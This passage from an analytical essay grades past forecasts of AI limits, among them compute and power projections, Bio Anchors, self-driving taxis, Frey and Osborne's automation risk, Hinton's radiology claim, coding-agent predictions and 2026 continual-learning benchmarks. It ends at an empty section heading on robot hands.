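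The paper projected that American data centres would have about 30 gigawatts for AI by 2030. The largest company might control a third of that and put 80% of its share into one training run, which would give the run 8 gigawatts. The 80% now looks doubtful, because Epoch AI later estimated that power use was split about equally between training, experiments and answering users. If only a third of the company's power went to the run, it would have 3.3 gigawatts instead of the 6 it needs. A company could still move most of its chips to training for a few months, but it would have to turn customers away.

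Customers already want more than companies can easily supply. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimated that the world's capacity to run models was growing 3.4-fold a year and demand about tenfold. The same formula, using the ratio of the two growth rates, gives the time until demand catches up. If capacity starts at five times demand, that time is ln(5)/ln(10/3.4), or about a year and a half. The starting ratio is very uncertain, because estimates run from 0.5 to 20 billion tokens a second for capacity and from 0.2 to 4 billion for demand.

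Engineers have found ways to do more with the available computing. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reported in November 2026 that the capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold. Users can also switch to smaller models. A shortage may therefore show up first as higher prices and usage limits, with no visible pause in the best models' progress.

The study projected that power would be the first constraint, followed by chips. So far the shortages have come in a different order. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* identifies advanced packaging, the step that joins processors to fast memory, as the main bottleneck in late 2024 and early 2025. The manufacturer TSMC had planned to package 33,000–35,000 wafers a month by the end of 2024 and then grow 60% a year, which implies about 54,000 a month by the end of 2025. Epoch AI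 puts the actual figure for that date at 65,000–75,000. As packaging expanded, memory rose from 52% to 63% of spending on AI chip components between early 2024 and late 2025, while packaging fell from 19% to 15%, according to Epoch AI.

Power and buildings have also become serious constraints. *What If We Run Out of Capacity?*, by the investor Tomasz Tunguz, collects executives' remarks on the problem. In one from October 2025, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said he might have chips in stock that he couldn't plug in. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) reports that grid capacity, permits and political opposition are increasingly limiting American projects. Even so, the record for computing capacity at a single site doubled every seven months up to June 2026.

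The overall projection is roughly on schedule. Epoch AI estimates that training compute has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, and that the largest known run, for xAI's Grok 4 in 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. Reaching 2 × 10²⁹ requires another 400-fold increase, which would take 4.3 years, until late 2029, if compute grows fourfold a year. Growth may slow before then. About a third of the growth since 2018 came from longer training runs, and Epoch AI expects runs to reach about nine months around 2027, after which extending them further would not be worthwhile. Companies would then have to add chips faster to keep up the same pace.

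### Biological Anchors

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra used similar arithmetic to estimate when a growing supply of computing would meet a fixed requirement. Her report, *Biological Anchors*, forecast when transformative AI would arrive, meaning AI that would change the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She estimated how much computing it would take to train such AI from several biological comparisons, such as the computing power of the human brain. She then projected how much companies would spend, how fast computing would get cheaper, and how fast better algorithms would reduce the amount needed. Her median date was around 2053.

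Scott Alexander's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Astral Codex Ten) finds that Ajeya Cotra's forecast was close on spending and prices but far off on algorithms. She assumed algorithms would improve by about 30% a year. Later estimates put the improvement at about 200% a year, meaning that the same amount of computing does three times as much as it did the year before.

Faster algorithmic progress would bring the date forward by roughly 12 years, from 2053 to 2041. If actual computing grows 3.6-fold a year, as Epoch AI later measured, combined growth is 4.7-fold a year when algorithms improve 1.3-fold and 10.8-fold when they improve 3-fold. Growth that takes 33 years at the slower combined rate takes 33 × ln(4.7)/ln(10.8), or about 21 years, at the faster one. Cotra's model was more complicated, with growth that changed over time, so this calculation shows only the rough size of the error.

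Her figure came mainly from a study of image-recognition programs, in which the computing needed to match a 2012 program had halved every 16 months, an improvement of 68% a year. She then lowered it, reasoning that researchers make faster progress on narrow, well-defined tests than they would on transformative AI. Later research found that algorithms improve much faster on hard tasks than on easy ones, where researchers have already made most of the simple gains. So her adjustment went in the wrong direction. She had also warned readers that she had done "very little research into algorithmic progress trends" and had spent less time on this part than on any other.

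Some critics think more than one number was wrong. The LessWrong reply objects that one comparison used the computing done by all animals during human evolution, over 90% of which came from nematode worms, and that averaging such figures can't make them sensible. Alexander answers that the highest and lowest comparisons roughly cancel out, so removing them would barely change the result. A reader, David Schneider-Joseph, raised a harder problem, which *Open Thread 422* repeats. Cotra judged how far algorithms lagged behind the brain partly by comparing dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. Those comparisons would have given nearly the same answer twenty years earlier or later, so they are weak evidence about the algorithms of 2020.

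Nobody can give the 2053 median a final grade yet, because transformative AI hasn't arrived. But graders can check the inputs to such a model years before its conclusion, and the algorithm figure has already proved wrong. This is a good reason to publish a forecast's inputs along with its date.

### The end of rising clock speeds

Some physical limits have held, such as the limit on clock speed, the number of basic steps a processor can take each second. Intel's fastest desktop chips went from 66 million steps a second in 1993 to 3.8 billion in 2004. At that rate, they would have reached about 6,000 billion by 2024, but the fastest desktop chips that year reached only about 6 billion.

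Heat stopped the increase in clock speeds. The power a chip uses is roughly proportional to its clock speed times the square of its voltage. For decades, engineers could lower the voltage as they made transistors smaller, so chips got faster without getting much hotter. Around 2005 they could no longer lower it much, because very small transistors leak current even when switched off. Running a chip faster also takes a higher voltage, so its power use rises with roughly the cube of its speed.

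Chip makers responded by putting several processors, or cores, on one chip. Two cores running at 80% of the original speed use 2 × 0.8³ = 1.02 times the power, but can do up to 1.6 times the work if the job can be split evenly between them. Nvidia's H100, an AI chip from 2022, has a slower clock than the 2004 Intel chip, yet it does about 10¹⁵ operations a second by carrying out thousands of them at once.

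Someone in 2005 could have correctly forecast that clock speeds would stay in the low billions of cycles per second and still have been badly wrong to conclude that computing would stop growing. Computing kept growing because chipmakers added cores, which works best for jobs with many independent parts. If 5% of a program has to run in strict order, extra cores can make it at most 20 times faster. Training a neural network divides unusually well because the chips can process many pieces of text at the same time.

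Epoch AI's latency limit exists because part of the training work still has to happen in order. Each batch of text passes through the model's layers one at a time, and the next batch has to wait for the updated parameters. The lower estimate of this limit would allow a training run about 6,000 times larger than Grok 4's, and engineers might raise the limit with faster connections between chips or larger batches.

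## Limits seen in deployed systems

What developers can build depends on chips, power and data. Once deployed, a system must also work every day, among the public, at a price somebody will pay. Pessimists have been most accurate about this later stage, especially about how soon machines would take over work in the physical world, but they were much less accurate about what software would be able to do.

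### A left turn across traffic

In *The New Division of Labor* (2004), the economists Frank Levy and Richard Murnane sorted tasks by whether anyone can write down rules for them. A bank can largely reduce a mortgage decision to a rule about credit scores. A driver turning left across oncoming traffic has to judge the size, position and danger of everything in view, and they found it "hard to imagine discovering the set of rules" that would reproduce that judgment.

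Frey and Osborne, in *The Future of Employment* (2013), treat that sentence as a claim that computers can't take over driving in traffic, and note that Google announced self-driving Toyotas six years later. The longer passage in Naughton's *Reflections on the revolution in automobiles* is more careful, since it calls the programming enormously difficult "at present" and makes an exception for highly structured situations. People rarely keep such hedges when they repeat a forecast, and the MIT News headline *Computers won't replace human capacity for problem-solving in workplace, authors write* has none.

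Levy and Murnane were probably right that nobody could write the rules for driving, but their forecast also depended on the assumption that a computer would need someone to write them. Engineers instead collected recordings of people driving and trained programs to predict what a human driver would do.

The claim lasted six years if driving with a person ready to take over counts, and sixteen if the car must drive with nobody at the wheel. Google's cars of 2010 had a person ready to take over. Around 2013, according to Naughton, they had covered half a million miles without causing an accident, about twice as far as an average American drives between crashes. But Sebastian Thrun, who led the project, said a car left to itself would make a major mistake about every 50,000 miles on freeways, which are the easiest roads. That is about five times as often as an average driver crashes. Waymo,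 the company that grew out of the project, opened a driverless service to the public in the suburbs of Phoenix in October 2020.

### The companies' dates

In 2013 Morgan Stanley forecast that cars would have "complete autonomous capability" between 2018 and 2022 and that driverless cars would have the whole market by 2026, according to The New York Review of Books. By 2017, the roboticist Rodney Brooks had collected 20 such predictions, mostly by executives. Eighteen were due by the end of 2025, and he counts none of those as fulfilled.

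Brooks judges strictly, because he doesn't call a car driverless if a remote worker sometimes advises it. A more lenient judge might count one or two of the eighteen as correct. Morgan Stanley's second forecast was wrong on any reading. By June 2026 Waymo's cars had driven a total of about 270 million miles without a driver, which is less than a hundredth of one percent of what Americans drive in a year.

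Some sceptics also claimed too early that they had been proved right. The column *Excited about AI and self-driving cars?* (Los Angeles Times, January 2024) described doubters as "ultimately validated" because the authorities had ordered robotaxis off the streets of San Francisco. California had suspended only one company, Cruise, which later closed. Waymo kept driving in the city and was expanding within the year.

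### Brooks's scorecards

On 1 January 2018, Brooks published a list of dated predictions, which he has promised to grade every year until 2050. In most of them, he predicts that something will happen no earlier than a given year.

| Prediction | Earliest date | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless taxis in a major US city, with fixed stops and limits on weather and hours | 2021 | About right |
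| Driverless taxis in a major US city that stop wherever the passenger likes | 2032 | Failed in 2024, if remote help is allowed |
| Driverless taxis in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities | 2028 | Still standing |
| A robot that gives old people physical help with several tasks | 2028 | Still standing |
| A robot that carries a parcel from the van into the house | 2028 | Still standing |
| An agreed "next big thing" in AI beyond deep learning | 2023 (and by 2027) | Doubtful |

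The second row shows his largest error. In January 2025 he wrote that Waymo's San Francisco service looked and felt like the one he had predicted, and that it had come eight years early. He didn't mark the prediction wrong, because people still helped the cars and the cars were more limited than human drivers in where they would stop.

Waymo's cars do get help from people. In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, Brooks describes three groups: customer agents; remote staff, who don't steer but can give instructions such as telling a car to ignore a dead traffic light; and gig workers who shut doors that passengers left open. Brooks reports a belief that the remote staff step in every few miles, but the companies don't publish the figure.

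In the same post he relaxed his definition for the 50-city prediction to include services with remote help, which was generous because it made the prediction easier to refute. But the same definition should apply to every row, and under it the 2032 prediction was wrong by about eight years, unless the services' awkward stopping places disqualify them.

He also marked the 50-city prediction as correct eighteen months early. Waymo served five cities in 2025 and planned to serve ten in 2026, so it would have to grow fivefold in 2027 to reach 50. He is very likely right, but a grader should still wait until the deadline.

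A prediction of "no earlier than 2028" is equally correct whether the event comes in 2029 or 2090. Brooks says that events have mostly gone more slowly than even he expected, but predictions in this form can't be marked wrong for that. A forecaster who said "no change" every time would also have got most of his correct calls right. Brooks deserves credit for saying so when executives were promising the opposite. His predictions with a closing date are riskier and more informative. He had predicted a "next big thing" beyond deep learning and counts language models as that thing, though he admits he had no idea it would be them and calls himself lucky on the date. Language models are a poor fit for that prediction because they are themselves deep learning.

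### Waymo in late 2026

Waymo's cars now give more than half a million rides a week, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026). In the company's own analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles, they were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers.

Deaths are rarer, so they take far longer to measure. If human drivers cause *r* deaths per mile, a fleet that is just as dangerous has a probability of e^(−*rN*) of driving *N* miles without one. This probability falls to 5% when *N* is about 3/*r*. Using a rate of about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, researchers at the RAND Corporation calculated in 2016 that *N* would be 275 million miles, which would take 100 cars more than twelve years of driving day and night. Waymo has only now covered roughly that distance, and a fleet that has had any deaths needs more miles.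 No test track could have settled the matter in 2018, however capable the cars were.

Waymo also had setbacks that autumn. On 11 November California barred it from freeways, after several of its cars entered a construction closure and one tried to get round highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides across the country, as it had in May, but continued its city service. By the end of the month it had also issued two safety recalls, one with no fix yet, according to Carscoops' *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026).

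In 2013, freeways were the part of self-driving that Google's engineers handled best. Staying in lane at a steady speed is easy to learn, but closed lanes and police roadblocks are harder because they are uncommon, and mistakes at freeway speed are dangerous.

Levy and Murnane's example of a limit, turning left across traffic, has failed, because driverless city taxis now do it routinely. The companies were right that driverless taxis would come, but their predictions were off by years on timing and by orders of magnitude on the number of taxis. Brooks predicted the service's slow spread far more accurately than the companies did, but he was too pessimistic about when one city would have it.

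### Frey and Osborne's 47%

Carl Benedikt Frey, an economist, and Michael Osborne, a machine-learning researcher, tried to do for every occupation what Levy and Murnane had done for driving. Their 2013 paper is the source of the claim that 47% of American jobs are at risk from computers. They worked as follows:

1. They took 702 occupations from O\*NET, a US government database that describes what each job involves.
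2. With a group of machine-learning researchers, they labelled 70 of these by hand, choosing the ones they felt surest about. A job got a 1 if computers could do all of its tasks, given enough data, and a 0 otherwise.
3. They picked nine O\*NET ratings that measure three engineering bottlenecks.
4. They trained a statistical model on the 70 labels. It learns a smooth function *f* of the nine ratings and turns it into a probability, 1/(1 + e^(−*f*)).
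5. They applied the model to all 702 occupations and called a job high-risk if its probability was above 70%.

| Bottleneck | Ratings used |
|---|---|
| Perception and manipulation | Finger dexterity, manual dexterity, work in cramped spaces |
| Creative intelligence | Originality, knowledge of fine arts |
| Social intelligence | Social perceptiveness, negotiation, persuasion, caring for others |

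To check the model, the researchers trained it on half the labels and tested it on the rest. Given one job labelled 1 and another labelled 0, it ranked them correctly about 89% of the time. This shows that the labels followed a consistent pattern, but not that they were right, because the labels used for testing were also the researchers' opinions.

The 47% figure is also a much weaker claim than most people who quote it think. It covers jobs that computers could do "over some unspecified number of years, perhaps a decade or two". Frey and Osborne wrote that they did not try to estimate how many jobs would actually disappear, and they left out wages, regulation and public resistance.

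In *Rethinking Automation Risk*, Broady, Dunson and Barr (2026) compared the risk scores with American employment and wages from 2019 to 2024. Employment did worse in high-risk and medium-risk occupations than in low-risk ones, as one would expect if the scores had predictive value, but wages rose in every group. The comparison is rough because the pandemic fell within those years and hit some low-paid service work hard for reasons unrelated to automation.

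### The three bottlenecks since 2013

The paper's limit forecast is easier to grade than the 47%. Frey and Osborne thought computers were unlikely, within a decade or two (by 2023 to 2033), to take over jobs that depend on any of the three bottlenecks. In their introduction, they also predicted more specifically that legal writing and truck driving would soon be automated and persuading would not.

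They had the order nearly backwards. People still drive almost all trucks. Language models draft legal documents, though lawyers have got into trouble for filing drafts with invented precedents. The 2026 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues showed that AI is already better at persuading than trained people in some settings. Persuasion is one of the nine ratings in the model, so any job that looked safe because it requires persuasion now has too low a score.

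Ten years on, Frey and Osborne, in *Generative AI and the Future of Work*, reassessed all three.

| Bottleneck | Their view in 2023 | Grade in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Social intelligence | AI can replace much online interaction, but not meetings in person or long relationships | Failed for persuasion by text, standing for physical care |
| Creative intelligence | AI can recombine existing ideas, but not make conceptual leaps | Failed in mathematics, unsettled in the arts |
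| Perception and manipulation | Largely holds outside structured places such as warehouses | Failed for city driving, standing for housework |

On social intelligence, they conceded that AI can potentially automate any task that people can do remotely. The European Training Foundation (2026), an agency of the European Union, still holds that AI can't perform tasks that need emotional intelligence and calls such skills uniquely human. But Broady and colleagues cite research in which AI systems recognise and respond to emotional cues about as well as people, or better. The Foundation's claim is hard to defend for written conversation, though it is defensible for a nurse calming a frightened patient by touch and voice.

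Frey and Osborne doubted machine creativity in 2013 because nobody could state human creative values clearly enough to put them in a program. This repeats the left-turn argument. They had seen that a car could learn to drive from data without anyone writing the rules, yet they expected creativity to need explicit rules. Models instead learned from examples and from people's ratings. In one 2024 study that Broady and colleagues describe, people rated jokes by the model behind the first ChatGPT at least as funny as human jokes.

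By 2023 Frey and Osborne had a better argument, based on the porcelain urinal that Marcel Duchamp exhibited as art in 1917. They asked what goal anyone could have given a machine that would have led it to produce that work. The argument is weaker for work with a clear goal. They had classed mathematicians as at low risk of automation because the job involves developing new principles, but a proof is either valid or not, and AI has since settled some of the most famous open problems in the field. Nobody has agreed on a test for art, so that part of the forecast can't be graded.

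The third bottleneck has held up best. Broady and colleagues argue that robots have largely overcome it. They cite a four-legged robot that plays badminton and a humanoid that recovers when it drops something, but both are demonstrations. Brooks wrote in mid-2026 that he had seen no convincing demonstration of a robot getting around an ordinary cluttered home, and that the "homes" in promotional videos are film sets with wide clear paths. He has sold robots for decades, so he knows the field, but his current company makes a rival kind of robot, so he also has a commercial interest. The claim that robot hands will stay clumsy is one of today's unresolved forecasts of AI limits.

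The 2023 paper's forecast is hard to refute because Frey and Osborne expected the bottlenecks to persist "in the absence of major breakthroughs" without saying what would count as one. They thought the upper limit of language models might not be far above the models of the day. Training in reasoning then took models far beyond that level. The forecast was wrong if that training was an ordinary refinement, but a defender can call it a major breakthrough.

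### Training radiologists

In late 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, told a conference in Toronto that "people should stop training radiologists now". He thought it completely obvious that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years, though he added that it might take ten. The first deadline passed in late 2021 and the second in late 2026.

Hinton's advice to stop training radiologists was bad. Deena Mousa reported in the magazine *Works in Progress* in 2025 that American programmes were offering a record 1,208 training places in diagnostic radiology, that vacancies were at an all-time high, and that radiologists' average income was up 48% on 2015. Training takes about five years after medical school, so if hospitals had followed the advice, the supply of new radiologists would have stopped just as the shortage worsened.

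Hinton's claim about ability is harder to grade because he named no test. In a Swedish trial of breast screening with over 100,000 women, AI sorted the scans by risk so that most needed one human reader instead of two. Radiologists in the AI group detected 29% more cancers with 44% less reading work. This is strong evidence that AI can improve radiologists' accuracy, but a person still read every scan. Hinton told the *New York Times* in 2025 that he had spoken too broadly, had meant only image analysis, and was wrong about the timing but not the direction.

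Even if he had been right about the images, the advice would have been sound only if reading images were a radiologist's whole job and demand for scans stayed fixed. Radiologists also advise other doctors, talk to patients and carry out procedures. Cheaper, faster reading also encourages doctors to order more scans, and if AI removes 44% of the work per scan, a hospital needs just as many readers once the number of scans has risen by 79% (1/0.56 = 1.79).

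### Code and agents in 2025

Two forecasts by heads of AI companies had much shorter deadlines. On 10 March 2025, Dario Amodei of Anthropic said that in three to six months AI would be "writing 90 percent of the code", and that in twelve months it might be writing essentially all of it. In January of that year, Sam Altman of OpenAI wrote that agents "may" start working alongside companies' staff before the year was out and make a real difference to what those companies produce. An agent here is a model that uses tools to carry out a multi-step task.

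| Forecast | Deadline | At the deadline | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI writes 90% of code | September 2025 | Missed for code in general; true in parts of Anthropic, according to Amodei | AI writes most of the code at leading AI companies in 2026 |
| AI writes essentially all code | March 2026 | Missed | Still not true in general |
| Agents join the workforce | End of 2025 | Partly true in programming, otherwise missed | Wider use in 2026 |

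Amodei didn't say whose code his 90% forecast covered. In April 2025 the heads of Google and Microsoft said AI was writing around 30% of the code at their companies, and nobody found anything close to 90% across the industry by September. That October he said the forecast had come true within Anthropic and at some of its customers. He was on time if he meant only Anthropic's code, but few listeners would have understood him so narrowly. AI's share of the work has become substantial at other companies since the deadline. Broady and colleagues report that Spotify has announced that most of its developers now only review AI-written code.

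Altman hedged his sentence with "may", so strictly nothing could refute it. Most people took it as a forecast, and Newport, in *Why Didn’t AI “Join the Workforce” in 2025?*, concluded in January 2026 that it had failed. In one of Newport's examples, OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent spent fourteen minutes trying to choose an item from a drop-down menu on a property website. This is a fair test because OpenAI's product chief, Kevin Weil, had said ChatGPT would fill in paperwork and book hotels that year.

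Newport is too harsh about programming. He mentions Claude Code and Codex, two coding agents, as successes of previous years that raised false hopes for 2025. But Anthropic first released Claude Code in February 2025 and OpenAI released its Codex agent that spring, so both count in Altman's favor. One of Newport's readers made a similar point, that 2025 had been the year of coding agents and not of agents in general. Another wrote that OpenClaw, a agent for home computers that appeared in November 2025, had changed their mind about the article.

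In the same piece, Gary Marcus says that the technology behind these agents would never be able to deliver what the companies promised. A missed deadline is weak support for that, because it only refutes a claim about 2025. In 2026, agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

### From demonstration to wide use

Brooks, in *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, argues that people go wrong by confusing the different speeds at which technology develops and spreads. By his estimates, a research idea takes ten to twenty years to become a solid laboratory demonstration. Software then typically takes twenty years or more to spread, hardware takes longer, and a technology must be widely used for over fifty years before it reshapes the economy. He heard a talk about a car driving itself on a German motorway in 1987, rode in Google's self-driving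 car in 2012, and now rides in Waymos.

Brooks's figures fit cars well but chatbots badly. A tenth of the world's population was using ChatGPT by July 2025, less than three years after its launch, because it ran on phones and computers that people already owned. Brooks could reply that rebuilding a company around agents is harder than starting to use a chatbot. His twenty-year figure would then be a forecast about organisations, and it is too early to grade.

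Rare events cause much of the delay between demonstrating a system and operating it reliably. In March 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona while its safety driver was watching a video. 4brad's *New NTSB report is out* explains that prototype cars often detect "ghosts", objects that aren't there. A car that brakes for every ghost is unusable, but if it dismisses too many detections it will hit something real. Suppose ghosts appear every ten miles and a real emergency every 10,000. A system that correctly dismisses 99% of the ghosts still brakes for ten of them for every real emergency. Uber left the decision to brake to the safety driver.

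A rare event can also affect every car at once and overwhelm a staff large enough for normal days. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, about 7,000 traffic lights went dark, and Waymo's cars were programmed to ask a person for confirmation at such junctions. Brooks puts the fleet at perhaps 1,000 cars. If 25 people were on duty and each request took half a minute, one request from every car would take 20 minutes to clear, and the waiting cars would block traffic when the city most needed clear roads.

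Needing human help makes a machine more expensive to run. A driverless taxi company saves drivers' wages but pays for sensors, remote staff and people to shut car doors, so Brooks expects the rate of human intervention to decide whether the business survives. Where wages are low, an employer may have no reason to buy a machine even if it works well.

Law and liability matter most where a mistake can't be undone. Frey and Osborne observed in 2023 that a driverless car can kill someone if it detects an obstacle that isn't there, while a chatbot's made-up reference is a nuisance. Hospitals still have radiologists sign reports, partly so that someone is accountable for them. Engineers can sometimes avoid a hard technical problem by changing the surroundings. Amazon's warehouse robots navigated by stickers on the floor, and cities replaced lamplighters with switches at a substation, which didn't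 require a robot that could climb a ladder.

Slow adoption is weak evidence that a machine lacks an ability. The arithmetic is the same as for a failed laboratory test. If there is a 50% chance that AI can do a job, and an 80% chance that employers would take more than five years to adopt a capable system, then five years without adoption only lowers the chance that AI can do the job to 44%. In *AI Productivity Growth Won’t Match the Computer Revolution*, Frey himself now expects disappointing productivity growth from AI, "not because the technology is weak" but because of a new bottleneck that earlier digital tools mostly avoided.

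Lay-offs can make AI seem more capable than it is. Broady and colleagues list large job cuts in 2026 at companies that were spending heavily on AI, and cite a report suggesting that the money for those jobs may be going to AI even where AI isn't doing the work.

The recorded reason for a delay in deployment is better evidence of a system's limits than the delay itself. California's freeway ban followed specific mistakes at construction sites and roadblocks, so it is evidence of a fault in the cars. If a hospital keeps its radiologists because the law requires a doctor's signature, that is not evidence of how well a program reads scans. Wide use needs the same scrutiny, since half a million rides a week depend partly on the work of people the passengers never see.

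## Recurring errors, and how to test a bottleneck claimed today

Limit forecasts have rested on seven kinds of evidence, and each kind has tended to mislead people in its own way.

| Evidence | What people used it to predict | How the limits fared in the cases reported | Usual error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher surveys | Dates for tasks and for human-level AI | 2016 medians: six tasks came early, six late, one on time. 2022 medians: nine early and none late, as of 2023 | Giving a round number of years without a model of progress |
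| Tournaments and panels | Scores and contest results a few years ahead | All four AI results in the 2022 tournament went further than forecasters thought likely. Of five benchmarks for 2025, two beat the forecast, two matched it and one fell short | Expecting slow early progress to stay slow |
| Public predictions and bets | Lasting faults in chatbots and image generators | Mixed: hallucinations persisted, the picture bet fell, geopolitical forecasting still stands | Wording that lets both sides claim a win |
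| Theorems and formulas | Tasks that a kind of network could never do | The theorems all stand, but the forecasts about multilayer networks and long tasks failed | Assuming engineers would keep to the theorem's conditions |
| Laboratory tests | Missing abilities, such as planning | Of eight failures, five have gone or mostly gone, one is unsettled, one holds only for a single unaided answer and one is durable | Treating one model or test format as the whole method |
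| Resource projections | Shortages of text, power or chips | Clock speeds did stop rising. Text did not run out before 2026. The limits for 2030 are still open | Leaving out substitutes |
| Deployed systems | Slow spread, and jobs safe from machines | Housework still stands. City driving and persuasion by text fell | Reading slow adoption as inability |

The third column can't show how often limit forecasts fail in general, because these cases are not a random sample. People retest famous failures and write up surprising misses, but forget dull predictions that came true. The rows also aren't comparable, since a survey median gives even odds of an earlier date, while a theorem allows no exceptions. Language models improved much faster after 2020 than almost anyone expected, which caused many of the misses, so those don't count as independent failures.

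### How limit forecasts go wrong

Seven mistakes account for most of the failures:

- Taking one system's failure for a limit of the method. Developers make hundreds of choices when they build a system, and a test of the finished product can't show which choice caused a failure. The fox wearing lipstick defeated DALL-E 2, but a differently built image generator drew it.
- Testing outdated models. If the length of task that models can handle doubles every seven months, a paper that comes out fourteen months after its tests describes systems with a quarter of the current reach. Pinker's remark that nobody used GPT-3 to write legal briefs aged in this way.
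- Reading scores linearly. People who add the same number of points each year expect too little from a score that is still low, as the MATH forecasters did.
- Holding all other inputs fixed. A shortage gives developers a reason to look for substitutes, and the first forecast of a text shortage left out filtered web pages and repeated training on the same text.
- Assuming that what is hard for people is hard for machines. The researchers surveyed in 2022 expected AI to master Angry Birds before it could write a school essay.
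- Letting the criterion move. If nobody has written down a threshold, a believer in the limit can call any success superficial, as Vitor still could by saying that GPT-4o hasn't "truly" solved compositionality.
- Confusing "not used" with "not able". Employers also weigh price, law and liability, and hospitals kept their radiologists for several reasons unrelated to how well programs read scans.

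Optimists make similar errors. Car makers mistook a good demonstration for a finished product. *AI 2027* predicted too steep a rise in SWE-bench Verified scores. Hinton assumed that hospitals would stop needing radiologists once programs could read images. Amodei's forecast that AI would write 90% of the code came true on time only if "the code" meant Anthropic's code.

High scores can mislead optimists just as low scores mislead sceptics. The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* gives several examples. GPT-4 did very well on programming problems published before 2021, when its training text ended, and much worse on later ones. An image classifier that seemed to recognise skin cancer relied partly on rulers, which often appeared in photographs of malignant lesions. A bar exam is a poor measure of a language model because the exam's designers assumed that candidates hadn't memorised large parts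 of the internet. The essay also suggests that uneven performance comes from the intrinsic limits of language models, but its examples can't establish that because each concerns particular systems at a particular time.

### Questions for a new claim

Someone who meets a new claim about what AI can't do could ask:

1. What result, by what date, would prove it wrong, and who decides?
2. Which systems does it cover, and may they use tools, saved notes or other models?
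3. How recent were the models, and how hard did the testers try to get the best out of them?
4. Which changes of format, tools, model and training have people tried, and did the failure survive them?
5. What else has to be true for the result to apply to future systems?
6. What would "no change" and "the trend continues" each predict?
7. Does the evidence concern what a system can do, or whether anyone uses it?

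Some famous claims fail on the second question alone. In 2022 LeCun and the philosopher Jacob Browning wrote that a system "trained on language alone will never approximate human intelligence". Developers now also train models on images and on the results of running code, so no success by these models can refute the claim. Even if the claim is true, we can infer little from it about these models.

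### Learning on the job

A language model normally doesn't improve over months of corrections as a new employee does, because its parameters, also called its weights, stay fixed while people use it. It begins each conversation with no trace of the last one unless other software has saved notes. According to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel called this a "huge huge problem" in 2025 and didn't expect a solution within the next few years. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, agreed with him. Sholto Douglas of Anthropic predicted instead that "continual learning gets solved in a satisfying way" in 2026.

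The obvious remedy is to keep training the model while it works, but this can cause catastrophic forgetting, in which changing the weights to fit new material overwrites what the model learned earlier. Developers routinely adjust a model's weights after its main training without wiping out its knowledge, and researchers have had methods that reduce forgetting, such as mixing old examples in with the new, for about a decade. Transformer therefore overstates the problem when it describes forgetting as no less inevitable in modern models than in the toy networks of 35 years ago.

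Patel sets out his case in Dwarkesh Podcast's *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*:

1. Current training works best where thousands of copies of a model can attempt an identical task that resets each time and has a checker.
2. Nobody can rerun an election, a lawsuit or the founding of a company a thousand times.
3. For work like that, a model has to learn from a few real experiences.
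4. Saved text grows with every user and every month, so the lessons have to go back into the weights, where training compresses them into general skill.

He fairly presents the opposing view that six months of experience could stay in a model's context window, the amount of text it can take in at once, if the window is long enough and the model learns well enough from the text in it. Today's windows are probably too small for that. If an employee reads and writes 20,000 words a working day, six months comes to about 2.5 million words, or over 3 million tokens. Claude Fable 5.2's window holds 1 million tokens, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026). But a threefold gap is small by the standards of this field, and good notes are shorter than a full record.

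Three benchmarks from 2026 tested how far saved experience can go while the weights stay fixed. Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, ran each system with and without its memory of earlier problems and measured

gain = (score with memory − score without) ÷ (maximum score − score without).

A system that scores 40 out of 100 without memory and 55 with it has a gain of 25%, because it picks up 15 of the 60 points it was missing. In one task, the system answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database with unhelpful column names, and some tables and formats change halfway through. The best gain was 25.4%, from Claude Sonnet 4.6 with access to its complete history. The same model gained 18.2% when it kept its own notes, and ACE, a dedicated memory system that cost more to run than any other, gained 8.6%. Systems often kept using early wrong assumptions after feedback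 had contradicted them.

In *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch*, Qin, Deng and colleagues (2026) gave five agents sequences of related machine-learning problems, usually with 30 minutes for each. One copy of each agent kept its files and conversation from problem to problem, and another started fresh every time. A quarter of the way through the time limit, the copies with experience led by an average of 24 points out of 100. By the deadline, the lead had shrunk to 1.2 points, and three of the five agents did no better with experience than without.

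The efficiency measure averages the best score so far over the half-hour and counts zero until the agent submits something valid, so a quick start raises the score a lot. Kimi K3, for example, reached its first valid solution 9.2 minutes sooner with experience. For an agent whose solutions score around 80, that alone would add about 25 points (80 × 9.2/30). Kimi K3's total gain was 21.3, so most of it could have come from knowing how to set up and submit. That is useful learning, but it isn't the growing judgement people expect of a colleague. Most of the comparisons also rest on a single pair of runs.

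The result that looks lowest is the hardest to interpret. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) has 120 professional tasks, each with five levels, and an agent must pass one level to unlock the next. Even with feedback and a second attempt, the best system, Claude Code with Opus 5, passed 47.7% of levels and finished 23.3% of tasks. *Continual Learning Exam* presents this as a sign of how difficult sustained learning is. But a system with the same 75% chance of passing every level it reached would finish 0.75⁵, or 24%, of tasks and pass about 46% of levels, close to the real result. These scores could therefore come from a system that learned nothing or from one that learned a lot while the levels got harder.

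The claim that AI systems can't learn on the job at all is false, because experience made them faster and sometimes better. The evidence so far supports a weaker claim, that saved experience gives them only part of what it gives a person. Simple remedies (notes, memory software, feedback) have partly worked. These benchmarks didn't test learning in the weights, so we can't tell from them whether it would work. They also didn't include the leading models of November 2026. Douglas's forecast probably won't come true by its deadline, although "satisfying" is vague enough that a defender could easily argue otherwise.

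### Robot hands

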